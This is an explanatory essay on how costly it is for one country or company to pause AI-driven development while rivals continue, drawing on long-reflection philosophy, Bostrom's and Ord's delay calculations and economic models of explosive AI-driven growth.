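# The relative cost of pausing alone when AI makes growth explosive

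## What a lone pause is, and why anyone would want one

A unilateral pause is a decision by one state or company to hold back some part of its technological development while its rivals continue. Some philosophers propose that humanity, once it has very powerful technology, should stop and think about its values before making irreversible choices, and they weigh the delay against everything the future might contain. Forecasters who study advanced AI ask what happens to a country that falls behind while other economies double in size within years or months.

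Suppose two powers are equal in wealth and arms, and both have AI that can do most of the work people now do. One pauses its research and the expansion of its industry for a year to consider what the future should be for, while the other carries on. If each economy had been doubling every year, the rival's is twice the size of the pauser's when the year ends. But the philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of humanity's potential. Whether the pause was prudent or reckless depends on which of these figures should count, and on what exactly the pauser stopped.

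### The long reflection

The case for stopping at all comes mostly from Ord and from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. MacAskill described what he calls the long reflection in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to nearly zero. It would then spend something like ten thousand years without moving to the stars or building civilisation to any one plan, while perhaps ten billion people worked on the question of what is of value. He said the delay would amount to nothing because humanity might last for billions of years. Even if civilisation lasted only one billion years, the delay would be one part in a hundred thousand of that time.

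MacAskill's reason is that people have been badly wrong about morality before. Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy, also thought that women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today hold views as bad, without knowing which ones. He would treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Someone offered a beer that is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to be poisoned should turn it down, because the bad outcome is so much worse than the good one is good. People rarely reason this way about ethics, and instead act as though the theory they favour were certain. A civilisation that did this as it set out for other galaxies would be settling them according to a theory its descendants might find appalling, and it could not easily call the ships back.

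The choice of moral theory could determine whether creating a vast population counts as a gain or a loss. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* takes an example from population ethics, the study of how to value worlds with different numbers of people in them. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theories count only how far each life is above or below some threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 1 and we create a trillion people with a welfare of 0.5 each. The world gains 500 billion units under totalism but loses 500 billion under the critical-level theory. Better engineering won't settle which theory is right, and anyone who fills a galaxy with such lives has in effect chosen between them.

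Nobody has fixed how long the thinking should take. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, collects estimates of "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from a research agenda by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill, who had said ten thousand in an interview eight months earlier. Because MacAskill's estimate grew a hundredfold in eight months, it should be read as "as long as it needs" rather than as a calculation.

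A much shorter version has since appeared. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that once AI can automate cognitive labour, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in a thousand. This conjecture assumes that moral insight accumulates with the sheer quantity of thinking, and one reader objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless somebody keeps checking them against the world. Still, the conjecture is the reason a one-year pause is worth discussing, since vast numbers of capable AI systems working on ethics might settle more in a year than ordinary seminars, which would settle very little. But the rival could use the same AI labour to develop technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. So when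 AI is capable enough to make a year of reflection productive, a rival that doesn't pause can also get much further ahead in that year.

People also disagree about whether the reflection should come before or after superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai 2026) that it should come before. He thinks humans are too bad at philosophy, too overconfident and too driven by status to build or oversee such systems, so the long project has to be repairing ourselves. Ord replied under the post that he had also pictured the reflection coming first, because in a well-managed world nobody would have to risk building superintelligence in a hurry. He gave thousands of years as the ideal length and millions as the upper bound.

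MacAskill now places it later. *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies explosive AI progress, presents the long reflection as one possible "viatopia", a waystation from which society is on course for a near-best future even though it does not yet know what that future looks like. *The most important thing we'll ever do* also puts the pause after superintelligence, with AI philosophers working on ethics before anyone takes over space. The two powers in the opening case are at or near this stage, since both already have the AI.

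All these plans are for humanity as a whole. *What is existential security* sets out Ord's sequence, in which humanity first reaches a state where the risk to its future is low and stays low, then reflects, and only then acts on its conclusions. Two powers competing for supremacy have arguably not finished the first stage. Critics such as Felix Stocker doubt that the stages can be separated, because making the world that safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space and global government. The economist Robin Hanson rejects even a collective long reflection. A lone pause would serve the same purpose as the long reflection, but without the safety that the original plan assumed.

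### What a pause could stop

"Pause" can refer to at least four stoppages, and they differ a good deal in what they cost.

An actor might stop AI research, which in practice means that it stops training more capable models but keeps using the ones it has. One commenter on Dai's post imagined halting at the 2031 level of AI, then applying the existing systems to medicine and manufacturing until people have cured cancer and brought the world up to an American middle-class income. Most people who call for an "AI pause" have something like this in mind.

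A pause might stop the growth of factories and robots, which would mean building no new power stations, chip plants or robots that build more robots. In that case the pauser gives up output directly.

A lone pause might stop the settlement of space, which could mean either of two projects on very different scales. One is to send people or machines to other stars and galaxies, the step that worries Ord and MacAskill. The other is to use the energy and materials of the solar system, which could happen much sooner. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, introduces a discussion of first-mover advantages in a race to industrialise the solar system, and of whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so there is a lot to gain.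 A promise not to settle other stars and galaxies would still let anyone use the solar system's resources.

Finally, an actor might put off only the final decisions about how resources are used, such as who owns the galaxies, what kinds of minds should live there, and which values a permanent constitution should protect. In principle, this doesn't reduce output at all. But a society can make such decisions by default. If private actors rush to grab whatever they can reach, as *For A Deep Reflection* warns, competition settles these questions without any deliberation.

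Ord's version of the long reflection delays radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence and a diaspora through the galaxy. Narrower and safer tools continue, and after study people adopt the delayed technologies whose risks turn out to be low or unavoidable. MacAskill's 2018 version assumes technology far beyond today's and rules out moving to the stars and building civilisation in one particular way. Neither version requires people to stop building factories, but the four stoppages affect one another. If AI research makes industry grow quickly, halting the research slows the factories too. A ban on using the solar system's energy would eventually cap growth on Earth.

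### Two ways to count the cost

Two bakeries on the same street each earn £200,000 a year. One owner, who expects to trade for forty years, closes for a year to decide what sort of shop she wants to run. Her absolute cost is one year's earnings out of forty, or 2.5%. Her relative cost depends on how much the bakery opposite gains that year as it takes on her customers and buys a second oven. If both had closed, each would have lost £200,000 and neither would have fallen behind the other, but both could have lost customers to a supermarket round the corner. A joint pause therefore has to mean that all the main rivals hold back under an agreement.

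A state's or company's relative standing is its output or military strength compared with its rivals', as a ratio or a share of the total. The output gap is the rival's output divided by the pauser's at the same moment. In the opening case the gap is 2, and the pauser's share of the two powers' combined output has dropped from a half to a third.

Relative standing seems to matter to a selfless pauser as well as to a nationalist, so a selfless pauser should not look only at the absolute cost. A pauser that wants the long-run future to go well needs some say in it, and if it falls far enough behind, its rival may make the permanent choices alone.

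### Growth, and the advantage it might bring

The size of the gap depends on how fast the rival grows while the pauser waits. The usual measure is the doubling time, which is how long an economy takes to double its output. By the rule of 70, the doubling time at a steady rate is roughly 70 divided by the yearly growth in percent. An economy growing at 2.3% a year doubles in about 30 years, which Forethought gives as the rough pace of countries in recent history. Explosive growth means world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years (the rule of 70 is less accurate at high rates).

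Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs doesn't change. American output is about eight times Britain's, and it would still be eight times as large after a century of equal growth.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises as output rises, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

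Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, and each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before it. If the first takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one. The sum of that series is sixteen years, at which point the formula gives infinite output, so no real economy could follow it to the end. At some level physical limits would stop output from growing, and that level is the growth ceiling. Well before then, a country with twice the output of another would also be growing at twice the rate, and an early lead would widen with no further effort.

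Such a curve is worth taking seriously because advanced AI might let a country turn output into more labour by building more chips and robots, and that labour would then produce more output. Forethought calls its conclusions speculative and notes that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

A large enough lead could give a country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The country might never use that advantage. Military superiority is the obvious route to it. Forethought is interested in another, in which a country outgrows everyone else until it produces nearly all of the world's output. It might do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

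A country, a trading bloc or a single company might gain such a lead, or give one up by pausing. Among countries, people usually think of the United States and China. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but a trading bloc of the United States and its allies already produces more than half, so in some respects the bloc is the more important unit. Forethought also considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world, and judges this unlikely, though plausible. A company would at least be better coordinated than a country.

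A state can require every company on its territory to pause, but a company can stop only its own work, and its strongest rival may be in the same city. If an American laboratory stops for a year and another American laboratory takes over its customers and staff, the first laboratory loses much of its standing, though the United States may lose none.

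## What the universe loses from a year of waiting

In 2003 Nick Bostrom estimated how much humanity as a whole loses, in absolute terms, from delay. He argued that this loss hardly matters, even though it looks enormous.

### Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste

Bostrom estimated how many people could live on the energy that stars now radiate unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could surround each star with computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second.

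Anyone who doubts that simulated people are possible can use his smaller figure. It assumes ten billion biological people around each star and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should prioritize reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, over developing technology as fast as possible. Each second of delay loses a huge number of potential lives only because the possible total is huge, and a catastrophe would destroy that total. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

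The exchange rate comes from the lifespan of galaxies, since ten million years is 1% of a billion. The number of lives per star cancels out, so a planner who expects ten billion people around each star should accept the same trade as one who expects far more.

### Ord's one part in five billion

Bostrom counted wasted starlight, while Toby Ord's figure of one part in five billion, from *The Precipice*, is the share of reachable galaxies that drift out of reach each year. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so some galaxies are already too far away for even light sent now to reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region we can still reach or influence the affectable universe. It is a sphere around us with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are today. The radius shrinks by about one light year each year.

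The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so a small fractional change in the radius causes three times that change in the volume:

ΔV / V ≈ 3 × Δr / r = 3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion.

Counting galaxies gives much the same answer. The shell we lose each year is one light year thick and has the volume of about 3,400 cubes, each a million light years on a side. Astronomers estimate 0.0009 galaxies per cube, so we lose about three galaxies a year. The whole sphere contains about 17.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 20 billion because the estimate is uncertain. Three out of 17.5 billion is one part in 5.8 billion. The agreement only confirms the arithmetic, because both counts use the same radius and the density of galaxies cancels out.

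The losses stay small for a very long time. The first two rows of this table follow from the yearly rate, and the others are Ord's.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Even the million-year reflection that MacAskill once suggested would put only one reachable galaxy in five thousand out of reach. The proportions are about the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

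The wasted starlight probably matters little. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a civilisation that learned to extract energy from matter in other ways, such as by dropping it into black holes, would still have almost as much energy available.

Ord's figure depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the "dark energy" that drives the universe's expansion has a constant density. If dark energy weakens enough that the expansion stops accelerating, there is no fixed limit on how many galaxies we could reach, and we lose less by waiting. If it grows stronger, it could tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving less time for a civilisation that waits. Measurements fit the standard model to within about 10%, but don't yet rule out the other two possibilities.

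### What would repay a year's wait

Suppose that the value of the long-run future is the product of three things:

value = P × N × Q

P is the probability that humanity settles space, N is the number of galaxies it can reach, and Q is the average good it does in each one. Waiting a year reduces N by one part in five billion, so it must raise P or Q by the same proportion to make up for the loss. If P is 80%, it would have to rise to 80.000000016%.

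If a pause increased the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the future would rise by 1.25%, which is more than the loss from waiting sixty million years. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a year of reflection makes the future 0.1% better would raise its expected value by one part in a billion, five times the loss from waiting that year.

Reflection is more likely to affect Q than P, since people would spend the year working out what is worth doing. Bostrom's 2003 argument was about survival, but a given percentage increase in Q is worth as much as the same percentage increase in P. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating the reduction of existential risk as the only priority for people who take the long view. That exclusive focus would make sense if every likely future were either extremely good or nearly worthless. If futures can also be mediocre,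 there is a lot to gain by improving the ones in which humanity survives.

However, a bar this low makes the harms of waiting matter as much as the benefits. If the year of waiting carries a one-in-a-million risk of an existential catastrophe that moving ahead would have avoided, the expected loss from that risk is five thousand times the loss of the galaxies. The expected loss from waiting therefore depends mostly on what might go wrong during the year, including, for a lone pauser, what its rival does. This is also why Ord and MacAskill want humanity to become safe before it reflects.

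In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) used this trade-off to model when to launch a superintelligent system. Waiting gives safety research time to make the launch less dangerous, but it also exposes humanity to other threats, such as war or pandemics. In his model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else, regardless of the number of galaxies.

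### When the loss is larger

One part in five billion is the right fraction if humanity will eventually run out of galaxies. If it will run out of time first, the fraction is larger. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity's existence at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay moves the curve to the right. If humanity is going to end on a fixed date, perhaps because of some natural disaster, it gains an extra year at today's level and loses a year at the final level:

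cost of delay ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × length of delay

If humanity lasts a million years, which is typical for a species, and spends nearly all of them at a high plateau, a year's delay loses about a millionth of the future's total value. That is five thousand times Ord's estimate from the galaxies. A year of careful thought would need to improve the future only slightly to make up for this, but the loss isn't negligible.

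A year of waiting can also be a gain. If humanity will end because of something it invents, and the delay postpones that invention too, then the whole curve shifts a year later, including its end. Nothing is lost, and humanity gets an extra year at today's level. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) argues that we know so little about which kind of ending to expect that the usual case for speeding up progress is in doubt. The same ignorance weakens the usual case against slowing it down.

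Discounting makes the loss far larger. Some economists apply a "pure time preference", counting welfare for less simply because it comes later. If a planner discounts welfare by 1% a year, delaying the entire future by a year loses about 1% of its value, which is fifty million times Ord's figure. A year's pause would then have to make the future about 1% better to be worthwhile, and nobody could be confident of that.

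Ord, like most moral philosophers, rejects discounting welfare itself. Discounting money makes sense because people in the future will probably be richer and get less out of each pound, but that reason doesn't apply to welfare. When researchers ask people about benefits to others, such as their own children or future generations, most are roughly indifferent to when those benefits arrive. Ord accounts for the chance that humanity won't be around by estimating that risk directly.

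Bostrom's and Ord's arguments also assume that welfare adds up impartially across people, places and times. We can relax this assumption a little, because if each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before, losing the last three matters even less. But someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist will care about how the pause affects the people alive during it, not about how few galaxies it loses.

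### What the wait costs people now alive

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway, and the fact that trillions of potential people never exist is no loss to anyone. Bostrom considered this view in 2003. If nobody alive today will live to see the benefits of settling space, extinction would take perhaps forty years of life from each living person on average, a disaster on a similar scale to poverty or disease. But if advanced technology could greatly extend the lives of people who survive until it arrives, people alive today have a strong reason to want it soon. A utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live should always choose safety over speed. Someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that many of them will die of old age during a delay.

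He returned to the question more than twenty years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million in a year's pause. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

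(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. That doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it does. The calculation treats a long shot at 1,400 years as a fair exchange for the near-certain loss of 40, and few people would accept that bet.

His next model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and the risk of catastrophe shrinks at a rate r. His solution amounts to launching when the risk has fallen to

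(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With his life expectancies, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. At that rate, the best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold drops to about 3%, because a short wait then removes much more of the risk.

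In Bostrom's model, when the risk is 10%, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it removes about 2.2 percentage points of risk. That threshold is probably too strict for a short pause. The model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the actual death rate is less than 0.8% (62 million deaths among about eight billion people), because most people are not yet old. With the actual rate, the year has to remove about 0.6 of a percentage point. This is still some thirty million times higher than Ord's break-even, which is based on the loss of galaxies.

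People who value extra years less when they already have many should wait longer, but giving priority to the worst off favours launching earlier, since the old and the sick are least able to wait and have less to lose. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, which makes a pause most valuable at that point. His summary of the best policy under many of his assumptions is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

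*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew sharp criticism. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds its case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, partly because he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote its conclusions as a general argument for speed and leave out the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He explains in the preface that he had also planned to analyse the timing with future generations included, but set that work aside and might never do it.

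As a rough calculation, suppose such a mixed view gives 10% of the weight to people now alive and 90% to the long-run future, and measures losses and gains as a share of what is at stake for each. With the real death rate, people now alive lose about 0.7% of what they stand to gain from a year's delay, or 0.07% after weighting. To make up for this, the pause has to improve the long-run future by about 0.08%, or one part in 1,300. This is a much larger improvement than one part in five billion, though a year of serious work on what to do with the galaxies might well achieve it. Other ways of combining the two views would give different numbers.

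How much the living lose also depends on what the pauser stops. The deaths Bostrom counts occur because medicine has not yet cured ageing and disease. He reckons that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, they could wait fifty years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than they would now run in ten. If two powers already have AI that can do most human work, and they put off only the settlement of other galaxies while hospitals and drug research carry on, their citizens lose almost nothing by waiting. Stopping AI research instead would deprive those citizens of whatever cures the next systems would have found.

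## How fast economies might grow once AI does most of the work

Both powers in the opening case doubled their output every year, but world output has never grown by even 30% in a year. People who expect faster growth than that mostly expect it because AI could let an economy buy workers the way it now buys machines.

### Output that makes its own workers

If a factory owner doubles the number of machines without hiring anyone, many of the machines will soon stand idle because the staff can only run so many. Investment alone therefore doesn't keep speeding up growth. But if AI systems and robots can do nearly everything the staff do, the owner can spend each year's profits on more machines and on more AI systems and robots to run them. Output and profits rise, and the owner can reinvest more the next year without waiting twenty years for new workers to grow up. If some of the AI systems do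 research, they also improve the machines, so the next round of investment starts from better technology.

Something like this loop may have run for most of history. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The loop broke from about 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output stopped producing extra people. Since 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year. Davidson thinks AI systems could take the place of those extra people.

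Economists dispute how much this history can tell us about future growth. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and so could rise tenfold again. If ancient growth was close to zero, the ratio of modern to ancient growth could be almost any number. History is better evidence that growth can rise by about three percentage points, and nobody has seen it rise by thirty. Davidson accepted part of this, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds.

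### The simplest equation

Economists often describe an economy with an equation like this one, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, adapt to AI:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. Doubling K alone raises output by only 23%. Doubling L and K together doubles it. If machines can do the workers' jobs, L is something that investment can increase, and we can fold the two into a single stock:

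Y = A × K

The owners reinvest a fraction s of output each year, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out. The growth rate of K is then

g = sA − δ

If machines produce output worth half their cost each year, and their owners reinvest 40% of that output while 5% of the machines wear out, the economy grows by 15% a year and doubles in about five years. Growth continues at that rate as long as A, the annual output per unit of capital, stays constant.

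Once A also rises, so does the growth rate g. Technology gets harder to improve as it advances. The estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the whole American economy implies that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25% (2 to the power 0.32). If research spending grows in step with the economy, each doubling of the machines also eventually raises the growth rate by about 25%. Ignoring wear on the machines and the time research takes to raise A, each doubling of output would take about 85% as long as the one before: three years, then 2.5, then 2.1, then 1.8. In Forethought's equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a much faster acceleration than this estimate supports. Under this estimate, an early lead would widen more slowly than in Forethought's equation.

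Some inputs, such as land and ores, may not grow along with the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this by writing output as Y = A × K^β, where β is less than 1 if doubling the machines less than doubles output. Growth still accelerates as long as β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β must be above 0.68.

They also show that growth could be explosive without any new technology, if machine workers are cheap enough. Using a rough estimate of the brain's computing power and the price of hardware, they put the cost of an AI that does one person's work at about $15,000. An economy that saves a fifth of its output would then grow by more than 30% a year, even if investments took a few years to pay off. But the $15,000 covers only chips and electricity, not the robot body needed for physical work such as bricklaying, and it assumes software as efficient as the brain.

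Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of full automation, find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research alone might not. A country that halted AI research after its robots could already build robots might therefore keep growing very fast, while one that halted its factories would stop the machines from making more machines, the main source of that growth.

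### Software, chips and factories

AI software can improve fastest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that trains a better system can use it almost immediately to develop the next one, whereas better hardware usually takes years of construction and manufacturing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, while people were doing most of the research.

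Once AI does the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the automated workforce, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that, with r in that range and no other obstacles, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Software efficiency would then double roughly once a month.

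Several constraints could slow or prevent an explosion in AI progress. Researchers need chips for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't set off an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI researchers have to become both cheaper to run and better at research, since a fixed population of AI workers can't sustain exponential growth. Training runs can also take three months or more, and the time between one generation of AI and the next can't shrink to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore predicts that growth will speed up for a while, then settle into a very fast but steady exponential until the technology reaches its limits.

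Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model that Robin Hanson published in 2001, in which computing capacity improved by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Chips have improved at that pace with human engineers. AI engineers might design better chips quickly, but building the plants to make them would be slower.

Davidson estimates that the stock of factories, robots and power stations could double in about a year soon after the arrival of general AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. He thinks it plausible that both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in "mere weeks" at the limits of technology. Both figures are tentative guesses about machinery that doesn't exist. The one-year estimate is more useful for judging a pause, because it describes the period in which someone would have to decide whether to pause. However, it covers only industrial equipment,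 which is just part of the economy.

Growth in each of the three stocks speeds up growth in the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, a point at which the equations give infinite output. The infinity is an artefact of the equations. The more important claim is that growth would become enormous within a short time, and this depends heavily on what the simulation leaves out.

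### What could hold growth down

Benjamin Jones thinks bottlenecks will largely determine how fast economies grow. When people get very good at producing something, it becomes cheap, and spending shifts to what they are still bad at producing. A single combine harvester in Illinois once brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours, yet farming now makes up only a couple of percent of GDP. Computing power became more than 30% cheaper each year for decades, but economic growth did not accelerate. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, shows that a few tasks that are hard to automate can prevent explosive growth even when automation is nearly complete. In Jones (2025), which applies the idea to research, the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them and how much the remaining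 tasks limit progress.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In a rough calculation using that value, if machines do half of all tasks for free and the workers move to the other half, output rises fourfold and then stops. If machines do 90% of tasks, output rises a hundredfold. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the gains would be only twofold and tenfold. Bottlenecks therefore cap the level of output, but the cap may be very high when little work is left for people. A hundredfold rise spread over twenty years would mean growth of 26% a year, so the dispute is largely about how quickly automation reaches the last tenth of tasks.

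Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect growth to take a long time to accelerate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate how automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and project the same process forward. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year, but output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines already do. They also base the pace of future automation on the past, so someone who thinks AI will automate tasks much faster than tractors and software did has little reason to accept the forecast, though they would need their own evidence for the faster pace.

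Physical processes also take time. More self-driving cars don't get anyone across town faster, and may make traffic worse. New scientific theories need new facts, and if finding them takes a larger particle collider, even an AI has to wait while engineers build it. Benjamin Jones pointed out that 30% annual growth would make people roughly a thousand times richer in 25 years, whereas all of human progress so far has raised American incomes to about a hundred times the starvation threshold. Davidson replied that much growth needs no exotic inventions. World output per person is around $10,000 a year. If AI and robots let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, output would rise a hundredfold, and doing that in 18 years would take annual growth of about 30%. His argument is stronger for advice, software and manufactured goods than for beachfront houses.

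Governments could also slow growth. Jones expects people whose skills or factories are about to become worthless to press for this. Many countries still don't make full use of technologies that already exist. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but think it would usually require lasting coordination across the world, because any one country would gain so much by going ahead. Tight regulation in a single country would affect its relative standing in the same way as a unilateral pause.

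In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) present a textbook model that produces a growth explosion, then list what else must be true for one to happen. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on the things that machines make rather than on scarce land or human company. Firms must expect enough customers to justify the investment, AI must speed up technological progress itself, and AI-driven cyber attacks must not destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this isn't a forecast. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

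### What forecasters expect

Most economists asked about AI expect ordinary growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, according to an investment newsletter's summary, *How fast is AI going to develop?* The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private baselines. Economists gave an average probability of 14% to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even if that happened, Karger and colleagues report, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. The AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

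These answers are evidence against a boom in the next few years, but weaker evidence about the case in the equations, where investment can buy unlimited labour. Even if AI beats people at many tasks, others would still need people, so that condition wouldn't be met. An older survey that Davidson discusses has a similar weakness. Its experts put average annual growth in output per person to 2100 at 2.1%, but nobody had asked them about AI or explosive growth.

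People who have worked through the full-automation case are more divided. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Benjamin Jones declined to give a number but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned growth of 10–15% a year, and that a researcher at the company has advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

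Two models by the same economist can produce very different growth rates if their assumptions differ. Anton Korinek is an author of the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years. He also led the three scenarios for 2030 that The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published in September 2026. In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Growth reaches 15% only in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In all three, the extra research done by AI adds well under one percent to labour productivity. The model behind these scenarios stops at 2030 and leaves out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, both of which make growth explode in the simulation.

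*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives a rising growth rate more simply, from the falling cost of automating one task after another. Like the other results, this one depends on that cost continuing to fall.

### Where growth stands now

World output was growing at an annualised 3.7% in October 2026, slightly above trend, according to a Bloomberg Economics tracker cited in *AI Helps the Global Economy Beat Its Trend* (Phoenix 凤凰网, 2026). US growth will probably be about 2.6% in 2026. Wall Street forecasters expect US growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027 (*Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, The Business Times).

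| Growth rate | Source of the figure | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | United States in 2026 | 27 years |
| 3.7% | World, October 2026 | 19 years |
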